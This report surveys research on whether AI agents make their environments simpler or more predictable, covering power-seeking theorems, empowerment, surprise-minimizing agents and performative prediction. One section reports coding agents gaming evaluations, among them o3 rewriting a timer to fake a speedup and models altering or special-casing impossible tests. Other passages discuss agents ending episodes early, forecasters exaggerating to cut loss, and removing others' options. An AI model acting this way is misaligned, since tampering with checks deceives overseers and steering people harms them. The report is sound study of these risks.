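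An agent that values its options has a reason to prefer simplifications it can reverse. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because that would reduce its options. The agent could still put the vase on a shelf, since it could take the vase down later.

The theorems concern optimal policies, the best possible ways of acting for a given goal, in a world with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that designers try to choose good goals, so the share of all possible goals for which a move is best may differ from the share among the systems people actually build. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. The result therefore depends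 less on assuming optimal behaviour, but we would still need to know which goals training tends to produce.

### Closing other agents' options

An agent can keep its own options open while closing those of other agents. In 1980 Hibbard wrote a program to play Othello, a two-player board game. It scored positions using a weighted sum of several features, and it learned the weights from experience. The program improved greatly when he added a feature equal to the number of moves it had minus the number its opponent had. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

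A program that plays this way can gain options and still have less to calculate, because its environment, which includes the opponent, becomes simpler. Suppose each side has eight moves, which makes 64 combinations of a move and a reply. If the program reaches a position where it has twelve moves and its opponent always has two, there are only 24 combinations. This is probably the strongest case for simplification as a convergent goal, because the agent gives up nothing and someone else loses options.

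But Othello is a contest, so every good move available to the opponent is a threat. A robot that depends on a mechanic would be worse off if it limited her to two possible repairs. Whether an agent gains by removing other agents' options depends on how often they would use those options to help it.

The theorems about power don't settle this either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the long run tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" power-seeking tends to disempower other agents. In the small tree above, going right is still best for four of the six goals whether or not the robot locks someone else out of rooms B and C.

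### Control over a varied world

Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S$ is what it later observes, its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \left[\, H(S) - H(S \mid A) \,\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the observation before we know which action the agent takes, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If the agent knows where it is, its empowerment is two bits, because its four actions reliably lead to four different places. If it has no idea where it is,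 it can't tell where any move will take it, and its empowerment is zero.

Having many actions doesn't help an agent if they all do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, which gives it zero empowerment. If one action has a different effect, the agent's empowerment rises to one bit, because it can choose between two outcomes.

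The formula also explains why an agent that maximises empowerment wouldn't want an empty world. In a locked cell where nothing changes, both terms are zero. If every action has a random result, both terms may be large, but they cancel out. Empowerment is highest in a world that has many states and responds reliably to the agent's actions. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as making one's actions as varied as possible while keeping them reliably related to observations.

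Seeking empowerment preserves variety better than simply preferring predictability would, but it protects only the variety that the agent can control. People's independent choices reduce the agent's empowerment if they make the results of its actions less certain. Salge and colleagues note that an agent seeking empowerment would avoid a local source of noise. They add that what looks like noise may only reflect the agent's ignorance, in which case the agent would do better to explore and improve its model.

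Experiments by Salge and colleagues show that the same drive can lead an agent to clear its world or to build in it. They placed agents in a small world of blocks, three wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. To choose a move, an agent sampled 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions for each option, counted the different places where it could end up, and took the option with the highest count. Over 1,000 turns, agents that could fly dug down and destroyed the blocks in the middle of the world, since blocks only got in their way. Agents that could climb one block at a time dug up earth and built staircases with it. Agents that could do neither mostly stayed put, because they couldn't have climbed back out of a hole. A different kind of agent placed in the climber's finished world had less empowerment there than the climber did.

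In another experiment, lava spread from one corner of the world. No agent died in about 50 runs, but the agents survived in different ways. Most built a small island and stood on it. Others dug a sealed cave, which gave them more room to move. Some stopped the lava with a dam and a trench, and only these agents removed the threat. Every run had the same starting position and drive, and the differences came from random sampling.

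The programmers programmed these agents to pursue empowerment and gave them an exact model of the world. The experiments therefore show what pursuing empowerment leads to, but not that agents with other goals would pursue it.

Turner and colleagues also criticise the measure because it counts only the observation at the end of a sequence and can miss control over what happens on the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that covers the whole path. It calculates the empowerment of a person who shares a world with a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the person's environment. A measure like this could help detect a robot that preserves its own options by removing someone else's. However, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula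 for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several agents that affect one another.

### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent copes better with a complicated world, so it saves less by simplifying, but it can also simplify with fewer resources. Suppose simplifying takes an agent 100 units of resources and saves it 4 per period, with no upkeep or other losses. It breaks even after 25 periods. A stronger agent might save only 2 per period but need only 50 units to simplify, so it would also break even after 25. If it needed only 25 units, it would break even in the 13th period, and if it still needed 100, it would take 50 periods. Greater capability could therefore make simplifying more or less worthwhile, depending on whether the agent improves faster at simplifying or at coping with complexity.

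A stronger agent may also lose more by simplifying, because it could have used more of what it removes. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two branches. The first leads to either of two outcomes, both easy to reach. The second leads to three, but two of these each require finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those actions, so in practice it has more power in the simpler branch, while an agent that knows the whole layout has more in the richer one. The example assumes that the hidden outcomes are worth having and that nobody else interferes.

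An agent's environment may include other AI systems that are also improving. Four systems that can each behave in 10 ways have 10,000 joint behaviours. If each can behave in 20 ways, they have 160,000, so an agent that had doubled its own capacity would face sixteen times as many possibilities. It would have a strong reason to keep the other systems from affecting one another, so that it could deal with each one separately. The others might resist this, or make themselves harder to predict if doing so burdened them less than it burdened the agent.

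People also add complexity. Sotala thought this might make a takeover harder, but since people often simplify by building extra structure, he concluded that it isn't clear whether the world is becoming easier or harder to take over. The theory doesn't determine whether more capable agents would simplify more. That depends on how quickly coping and simplifying each become easier, and on whether other agents' options are mostly useful or mostly threatening.

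## What do agents do when rewarded for predictability?

Agents rewarded for predictability learn to calm their surroundings, but they also learn to hide, move somewhere quieter, and even end the game early. In almost all the experiments, the designers made predictability part of the reward, so the results show how an agent would pursue it, but not whether an agent with some other goal would do so.

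### Stabilization in the 1990s

The idea of building such agents is older than the methods now used to train them. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, pointed out that people have imposed much of the regularity we take to be natural, because regularity makes planning and learning easier. He asked what it would mean for an artificial agent to impose order deliberately to improve its own learning. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, applied the argument to agents that deal with the same world for a long time. Such an agent can exploit the regularities it finds and also create and maintain new ones.

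The two later wrote *The stabilization of environments* (1995) with Grass. Sotala's post quotes their list of six types of stability, all drawn from everyday human life:

| What stays the same | Example | What the person changes |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Clean glasses go back to the same cupboard | Surroundings |
| Schedule | Dinner is at the same time every day | Mostly habits |
| Resource availability | The pantry never runs out of staples | Surroundings |
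| Satisfaction (which goals go together) | A tenant checks the mail on the way in | Habits |
| Plan use | A conference-goer books the same late flights whatever the programme | Habits |
| Cues | A paper left on the desk is a reminder to read it | Surroundings |

The last column applies this report's definition of simplifying an environment and is not part of their list. Only three of the six types clearly meet that definition. The others make the person more regular but leave the world largely unchanged.

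As in Toast's kitchen, none of the six requires the environment to contain fewer kinds of things. Agre and Horswill describe stabilization as fixing the relationship between an agent and the materials it uses, so that the agent finds its hammer or its open box of corn flakes in familiar situations. The hammer could be left anywhere in the house, but its owner keeps it in familiar places. But stabilization was an engineering proposal based on human habits, and it offers little evidence about what agents would learn to do if left to find their own way to predictability.

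### Surprise as a penalty

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent plays in episodes, such as a run of 500 moves in a video game. At each step:

1. The agent takes in the current state, its model of the states it has seen so far in the episode, and the step number, and chooses an action.
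2. The game moves to a new state.
3. The agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that its model gave to that state, $r = \log p_\theta(s)$. This is the negative of the surprise.
4. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the model.

Once the agent has collected enough experience, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to favour actions that led to more reward. In the basic version, the model starts from scratch in each episode.

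The Tetris experiment used a board four squares wide and ten high, with pieces made of three squares. The agent's model was a list of how often each of the 40 squares had been full during the episode. If a square has been full in a tenth of past boards, the agent receives a penalty of about 0.15 bits when it is empty and about 3.3 bits when it is full. These penalties are added up over the whole board. If the board is usually nearly empty, a growing pile of pieces therefore raises the total penalty, and clearing a row lowers it by returning the board to a familiar state.

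Since average surprise can't fall below entropy, an agent that keeps its average surprise low must be keeping its states within a narrow range.

The policy also has to account for the updating in step 4. An action changes both where the agent is and what it will find surprising later, so the policy receives the model and the step number along with the state. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. Building is surprising because the unfinished shelter is unfamiliar, but the view from inside is steadier than the weather outside. Like other simplifications that have an initial drawback, building is worthwhile only if the episode lasts long enough.

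### What the agents learned

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two curiosity-driven methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They also trained "oracle" agents directly on each game's objective. In Tetris, across six training runs with different random seeds, the SMiRL agent learned near-perfect play after 3,000 rounds of training. It stopped losing games and matched the oracle without receiving the game's reward. The curiosity-driven agents played worse over time because they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

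The entropy of the boards, estimated from only three seeds, was 17.1 under random play, 18.6 under RND (the curious agent), and 5.2 under SMiRL. RND barely increased the variety that random play produced, while SMiRL removed most of it.

The results were similar in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, again with six seeds. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge enemies' fireballs, while the curious agents took more damage as training went on. In three further tasks, with 12 seeds each, a simulated humanoid had to avoid falling off a cliff, a moving treadmill, or a pedestal where objects flew at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three. The curious agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since there are many different ways to fall.

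These agents all reduced the entropy of what they observed, but most of them did not simplify their environment. Kirsh distinguishes between adapting oneself, moving elsewhere and adapting the place. The humanoid braced itself against the ground, and because its observations consisted of its own joint angles and limb velocities, it was steadying its body. The Doom agent moved out of the way while its enemies kept firing. In a maze called HauntedHouse, the agent could escape its pursuers by finding a room they could not enter. Searching for the doors meant more surprise early on but much less later. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room and needed an added reward for visiting new places. Even then, the agent moved away from its pursuers without changing the rest of the maze.

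Tetris is the clearest case of simplification, because the agent removed blocks from the board. Results from two Atari games offer some support. In Carnival, the SMiRL agent reduced the number of moving objects, and in Assault it hid on the left of the screen and was good at shooting ships. An agent rewarded for predictability will apparently remove objects that cause disturbance when it can shoot them. The reward did not account for what those objects were worth to anyone else.

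Berseth and colleagues also had to stop agents from ending episodes early. In Doom, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers made the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly piled pieces into a single tower and lost, partly because the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so each extra move can only lower the total. The researchers changed the game so that the board reset after a loss but the episode continued, and the agents then had to learn to clear rows. In further tests with fixed episode lengths, agents also fell less often from the cliff and the pedestal, so the useful behaviour doesn't depend on early endings. At least in the video games, though, it did depend on designers noticing the early endings and preventing them.

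This is early work with small networks and simple models of the world. Berseth and colleagues regarded surprise over long periods without resets as an unsolved problem, and that setting matters most for an agent operating in the real world.

### The dark-room objection

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is the proposal that living things act to keep surprise low. (More exactly, they keep down an upper limit on surprise, which he calls free energy.) Critics object that an animal acting this way would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Real animals explore, play and look for food, so the theory seems wrong. The objection also applies to SMiRL, because in a calm setting the easiest way to avoid surprise is to do nothing.

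Berseth and colleagues accept this for calm settings but reply that the real world isn't calm. They call an environment unstable if unexpected events keep increasing its entropy even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, for example, pieces keep falling however well the agent plays, so it can't avoid surprise by sitting still and has to learn a skill.

Berseth and colleagues measure instability by comparing a surprise-seeking agent and a surprise-avoiding agent, SMiRL, with random play. They add the two agents' changes in entropy, and a negative sum marks the game as unstable. In Tetris, seeking surprise added 1.5 to the entropy and avoiding it removed 11.9, for a sum of −10.4. In the Atari game Berzerk, seeking surprise added 17.2 and avoiding it removed only 2.9, for a sum of 14.3. Random play in Berzerk already has nearly as little entropy as the surprise-avoiding agent could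 achieve. In River Raid, that agent ended up with slightly more entropy than random play. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games because these games have little instability to reduce, and they chose unstable environments for their main tests.

Their answer works, but it limits the claim, because surprise avoidance produces skilled behaviour only while something keeps disturbing the agent. Once the robot has finished its shelter, it has built itself a dark room and has no reason to leave until the shelter needs repair. The answer also leaves the concern about simplification in place. An agent that can't find a dark room in a turbulent world has a reason to build one if it is capable enough, and people may be part of that turbulence.

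Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) give a different reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. They argue that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that evolution has given most creatures expectations that a dark room would violate. If an animal's model gives a 99% probability to eating on any given day, a day without food carries about 6.6 bits of surprise. If that expectation is built in, the hundredth hungry day is as surprising as the first, so the animal goes out to look for food. But if an agent started with no expectations and counted what it saw, then after 98 hungry days it would give another one a probability of about 99%, and the surprise would be close to zero.

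SMiRL adjusts its expectations in this way, and Berseth and colleagues contrast it with methods that encode the task's reward as a fixed expectation. They also showed how much the expectations matter by starting the agent's record in Tetris with pictures of boards they wanted it to produce, one with the blocks in a box shape and one with a checkerboard. The agent built towards those patterns, and with the checkerboard in its record, a neatly cleared board was no longer the least surprising one.

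The reply defends the free-energy principle by treating goals as expectations. A creature that "expects" to be fed behaves just like one that wants food. This makes the principle hard to refute, but it also means we can't predict from the principle alone whether an agent would make its world simpler. We would also need to know what the agent expects. Sotala made the same qualification when he wrote of predictability that aligns with the agent's goals.

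*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen et al., 2024) describes an agent that learns whether to seek or avoid surprise, depending on which gives it more control over the entropy of its environment. It looks for novelty when its environment is quiet and tries to impose order when it is chaotic. Such an agent would leave the dark room, but it would still have a reason to make a chaotic city more predictable.

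### When the environment is people

Designers can also combine surprise avoidance with another goal. Berseth and colleagues added a weighted SMiRL reward to the ordinary task reward, which sped up learning on their harder tasks and reduced falls and deaths. They suggested that a similar penalty might discourage unusual behaviour that the reward's designer had not anticipated.

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, used the same combination in an environment where the unpredictable part was office workers. Each day, their controller receives an electricity utility's hourly prices and sets its own prices for the workers in a building, who shift their electricity use to save money. The controller tries to minimize what the building pays. The surprise term rewards it when each hour's consumption is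 close to what it has been on earlier days.

The workers were simulated, in preparation for an experiment in a real building. With a weight of 0.12 on the surprise term, the controller reached its best performance after about 50,000 training steps, compared with about 110,000 for a controller rewarded only for saving money. Both ended with equal savings, but consumption was steadier with the surprise term. At a weight of 0.01 the term made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more the controller settled on worse prices than the one rewarded only for savings, perhaps because it explored too little. The graphs show how much the results varied between neighbouring training steps, but not how much they would vary if someone repeated the training.

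The controller moved consumption out of the expensive hours and packed it into the time just before them. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that large peaks of this kind would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. They argue that this isn't a defect of surprise minimization, because the reward left out the cost to the grid. That is fair, since the controller was doing what its reward asked. But the way they measure entropy explains why the surprise term did nothing to prevent the peak. They treat consumption in each hour as following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

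$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$$

This formula doesn't include the average level of consumption, so halving the day-to-day spread removes one bit whether the hour is usually busy or usually idle. A spike that occurs at the same time every day is therefore as good as a gentle curve.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the worry about AI systems and people. The controller set prices that made the workers do much the same thing every day, rather than only getting better at forecasting what they would do. Arnold and colleagues argue that this also benefits the workers, who can form habits in a stable system instead of having to make sense of an unstable one. They may be right, but the simulated workers have no use for an irregular day, whereas a real worker might stay late to finish a project or come in early to collect a child afterwards. The surprise term would penalize both.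 The experiment also measured how steady consumption was over time, not how much workers differed from one another, so people with different but fixed routines would meet the controller's objective.

The ordinary controller also made consumption steadier as it learned, though later and by less. This is probably because its prices settled once it had found good ones, and the workers' responses settled with them. So if a trained system's surroundings become steadier, that isn't enough to show that the system benefits from the change.

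### Coding agents that change the test

Today's coding agents (language models that write and run software) sometimes change the conditions of a task instead of solving it. They might seem better evidence for Sotala's proposal than any of the agents above, because their designers did not reward them for predictability.

The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. In one case, o3 had to make a program faster and instead rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating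 the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. That figure covers every way of cheating, including code that recognises a test and returns the answer it requires, so GPT-5 altered the tests in a smaller share of runs. Newer models have since replaced o3 and GPT-5, and these rates may not apply to the newer models.

Rewriting a timer and removing an impossible test both look like score-gaming. Rewriting the timer does simplify the environment in a narrow sense, because a clock that could show many times now shows only a fast one. But a clock stuck on a slow time would be just as predictable, and no agent that wanted a good score would choose it. The impossible test is a clearer case. A test that contradicts the instructions fails every time an honest solution runs, so its result has no entropy, and an agent that has seen it fail twice should expect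 it to fail again. Removing it improves the score without making anything easier to predict.

A better example of simplification would be a coding agent that fixed a program's random seed or tied the program to one version of a library. Programmers do both to make results repeatable, so the agent may simply be copying them, and a repeatable result usually helps it pass. To test whether an agent seeks predictability or only a higher score, researchers could include a test that passes or fails at random and truthfully tell the agent that this test doesn't affect the score or the rest of the task. An agent interested only in the score should leave the test alone, so one that works to make its result consistent would be spending that effort for predictability.

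## Can a predictor make the world easier to predict without being asked to?

A predictor can make the world easier to predict if training or selection gives it credit for the later effects of its predictions. Its error falls when its targets become easier to predict, so it doesn't need a separate reward for predictability like the one SMiRL uses.

Suppose a news site has 100 regular visitors and a system that predicts which story each of them will click. Fifty visitors read only sport, and the system always predicts their clicks correctly. It is right about the other 50 a fifth of the time, so its overall accuracy is 60%. It could improve by learning more about the second group. But if 25 people in that group stopped visiting, its accuracy would rise to 73% even though it predicted the remaining visitors no better than before.

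*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs that its own outputs cause. Such shifts can be harmless or even the system's purpose. For example, a collision warning makes a driver brake, so the predicted collision doesn't happen.

Krueger and colleagues also separate three claims about incentives. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn to behave that way more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. The news system has an incentive to drive away its unpredictable readers, but the incentive may not be revealed, because training may never connect a recommendation with who visits next month.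 Even if training does connect them, the system may not pursue the incentive, because it may not learn which stories drive people away. Arguments that a simpler world would help an AI system, like those for Sotala's proposal, show only that the incentive is present.

### A test with two targets

Krueger and colleagues built a prediction problem simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case it is exactly zero.

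The loss here is the sum of the squared errors on the two numbers. An honest learner predicts zero for both, for an expected loss of $\sigma^2 + 1$ per step. If the learner instead always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number, its expected loss on that number rises to about $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. But the first number then stops varying, so the learner can predict it perfectly. This lowers the total loss whenever $\sigma^2$ is more than 0.25. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, for example, the loss falls from 2 to about 1.25.

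A myopic learner never learns this. The variance of the first number at this step depends on a prediction it has already made, so a higher prediction now affects the current loss only by adding the extra 0.25. Ordinary training, which corrects the prediction a little after each error, therefore pushes it back towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, each correction removes 2% of the distance on average, so a learner that started at 0.6 would typically drop below 0.5 within ten steps. In the experiments, ordinary training passed the test, and the learners almost never exploited the shift.

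Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the problem. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, and each learner still corrected its predictions in the same short-sighted way. But a learner that had been predicting above 0.5 now had an easy first target. It tended to have a lower loss when the method compared the learners, so the method copied it.

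Such learners arise by chance because random data shift their predictions. At a learning rate of 0.2, predictions for the second number would spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about one in six would be above 0.5 at any moment. Large populations contain more of these outliers, and short intervals give the method more opportunities to copy them. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations and shorter intervals both raised the failure rate, and that large populations often failed.

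### Why myopia is hard to guarantee

The second test gave agents a choice between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximize only the current reward, so an agent passed by defecting. Agents trained in the ordinary way passed again, but those trained with population-based training often failed.

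Some agents cooperated even when the population method compared them after every single step, so the longer period over which it usually judges them does not fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step ago, and is now receiving the benefit. Copying the current high scorers then spreads cooperation, even though no part of the process plans ahead.

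The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues trained a single agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. An agent that cooperates for a spell and then defects for a spell mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its averages can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection. This happened only from a contrived starting point, and without it the agents always learned to defect. Still, a designer can't assume that a system set to ignore future rewards will behave as if it ignores them.

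As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over it. In both tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training, except with small populations and frequent comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

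### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learns only to predict clicks. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts what the user will click and puts one article at the top. The user's interest in that type of article then grows. Users of the same type as this one also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

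With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had caused more change if accuracy was above 60% and less if it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

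The simulation can't be used to measure how much real recommenders change their users, because Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to change in response to what they see. They claim that the training method affects how much and how fast users change. The evidence for this is weaker than in the simple tests, because context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, failed to reduce the shift. Swapping should have reduced it if learners were gaining from their own earlier influence. Population-based training may instead have spread good predictors faster, and good predictors may change these simulated users more. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy only partly addresses this, since accuracy also rises as the audience narrows. Krueger and colleagues instead attribute the failure of context swapping to differences that develop between the copies,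 which may require a learner to behave differently in each.

### Learning and steering

The problem of predictions that affect their targets is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

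Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this into machine learning. They define a model's performative risk as its expected loss on the data that result from using it:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's settings, $\ell$ is the loss on a single case $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases once people respond to that model. In ordinary machine learning, the distribution is fixed and $\theta$ appears only in the loss.

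One of their examples, a biased coin, works equally well as a story about restaurants. Suppose half of a city's new restaurants are in good locations, where 70% survive their first year, and half are in bad locations, where 30% do. A website begins to publish forecasts, and diners prefer restaurants with good ones. For every ten percentage points that a forecast is above 50%, the restaurant's chance of survival rises by two points, and it falls in the same way for forecasts below 50%. With squared error as the loss, three forecasters would do as follows:

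| Forecaster | Forecast for a good location | Restaurants that survive there | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on records from before the website | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until its forecasts stop changing | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Chosen for the lowest performative risk | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The last forecaster has the lowest loss of the three, although its forecasts are the least honest. It exaggerates because a forecast of 83% moves survival further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. In bad locations it forecasts 17%, and survival falls from 30% to 23%, so some restaurants close because of a forecast that was exaggerated to reduce loss.

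Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the two ways to lower performative risk as learning and steering. If $\phi$ is the model already in use and $\theta$ is its replacement, then

$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \left[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\right]$$

The first term is the new model's loss on the population as it stands, which learning can reduce. The bracket is the change in its loss when the population responds, which steering can make negative. Replacing the 75% forecast with the 83% one raises the first term by about 0.007. The diners' response then lowers the loss by about 0.011, so the exaggeration reduces the loss overall.

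### What retraining does to the world

Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to the exaggerated forecast. The website's first model forecasts 70% survival, but 74% survive, so retraining changes the forecast to 74%. The next two rounds bring it to 74.8% and then almost exactly 75%, where it stops because the new records match it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is suitably curved and people don't respond too strongly. Otherwise the forecasts may never settle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists oscillation among the risks of performative models. A traffic service could cause this by sending drivers each day to whichever road was empty the day before.

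Retraining can make the world harder to predict. Suppose every new restaurant has a 50% chance of surviving, but diners follow forecasts so closely that each ten points of forecast above 50% adds eight points to that chance. If a forecaster predicts 100% for every restaurant, 90% survive and the loss is 0.10. Retraining lowers the forecast to 90%, then 82%, and eventually 50%, where the loss is 0.25, the highest for any forecast in this example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, where retraining ends at the highest possible performative risk.

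Retraining can also make the world more predictable without rewarding the model for it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, so the forecast affects the outcome. In their example, only three forecasts remain accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper keeps retraining the system to forecast the probability that its last forecast produced, the forecast will settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. For a forecast that starts near 60%, the uncertainty about whether there will be a run falls from about 0.97 bits to 0.47 bits.

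A system that chooses its forecast to get the best expected score is more worrying. Suppose its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is also the basis of the usual training loss for language models. If it could choose only among the three accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, it would avoid 60% and be indifferent between the other two, although the bank would probably survive at 10% and probably fail at 90%. Without that limit, it would score best by forecasting about a 97% chance of a run, which would make a run about 94% likely and reduce its average log loss to 0.36 bits. That forecast would exaggerate the risk and help to break the bank.

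Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, across scoring rules and under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it brings about, unless it gives some outcomes a probability of 0 or 100 percent. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about what results from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. For questions with two possible answers, scoring rules can make the mismatch arbitrarily small if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But these rules are impractical because errors near some probabilities would count vastly more than equal errors near others. No rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small for questions with three or more possible answers. Even an accurate forecaster may prefer some self-fulfilling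 forecasts to others.

Their alternative is to train the system by comparing each forecast with what happened and adjusting it as if a different forecast would have led to the same outcome. Retraining works this way. The self-fulfilling forecast that the system reaches depends on where training started, not on which forecast would score best.

### Harm without an incentive

A predictor can do harm even if it has no incentive to steer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) warns that doctors can harm patients by basing treatment decisions on accurate prediction models. Suppose 60% of a group of patients die with an aggressive treatment and 90% die without it. A model correctly marks them as high-risk, and doctors withhold the treatment because it seems futile. Their death rate rises to 90%, and their outcome becomes easier to predict, with its entropy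 falling from 0.97 bits to 0.47. The model appears to have been right, and if the hospital retrains it on the new records, it will predict an even higher risk.

Taking a prediction at face value can also make it false. Krueger and colleagues mention a data set in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than others because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of that low risk, their risk would rise.

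Checking a model's accuracy may not reveal its influence. The restaurant forecaster's prediction of 75% is exactly right, even though the prediction itself caused five of those percentage points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions can't be distinguished from real outcomes by any efficient test from a chosen set. To measure how much a predictor changes the outcomes it predicts, we would need to compare people who receive its predictions with people who don't, or at least vary the predictions at random.

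### How much a predictor can steer

A small website with a few dozen readers can't do much to a city's restaurants. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this kind of influence for companies that run online platforms. A company's performative power is the largest average change in its users that it could cause by any of the actions open to it:

$$P = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d(x_i, x_i^{a})\right]$$

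Here $n$ is the number of users, $x_i$ is the current data on user $i$, $x_i^{a}$ is what those data would be if the company took action $a$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. Suppose a video site could change its rankings in only two ways. One would change each user's viewing by an average of three minutes a day, and the other by ten. The site's power over viewing time is then ten minutes a day.

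Hardt and colleagues proved that, if the loss doesn't change too sharply with the data, performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering people instead of only learning to predict them. A company with no such power can do no better than predict people as they are. They compare such a company to a small firm that has to accept the market price. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and the ability to personalise predictions increases it. Two competing firms with interchangeable services can have none. So whether a predictor has an incentive to simplify people's behaviour depends on its market position as well as its training.

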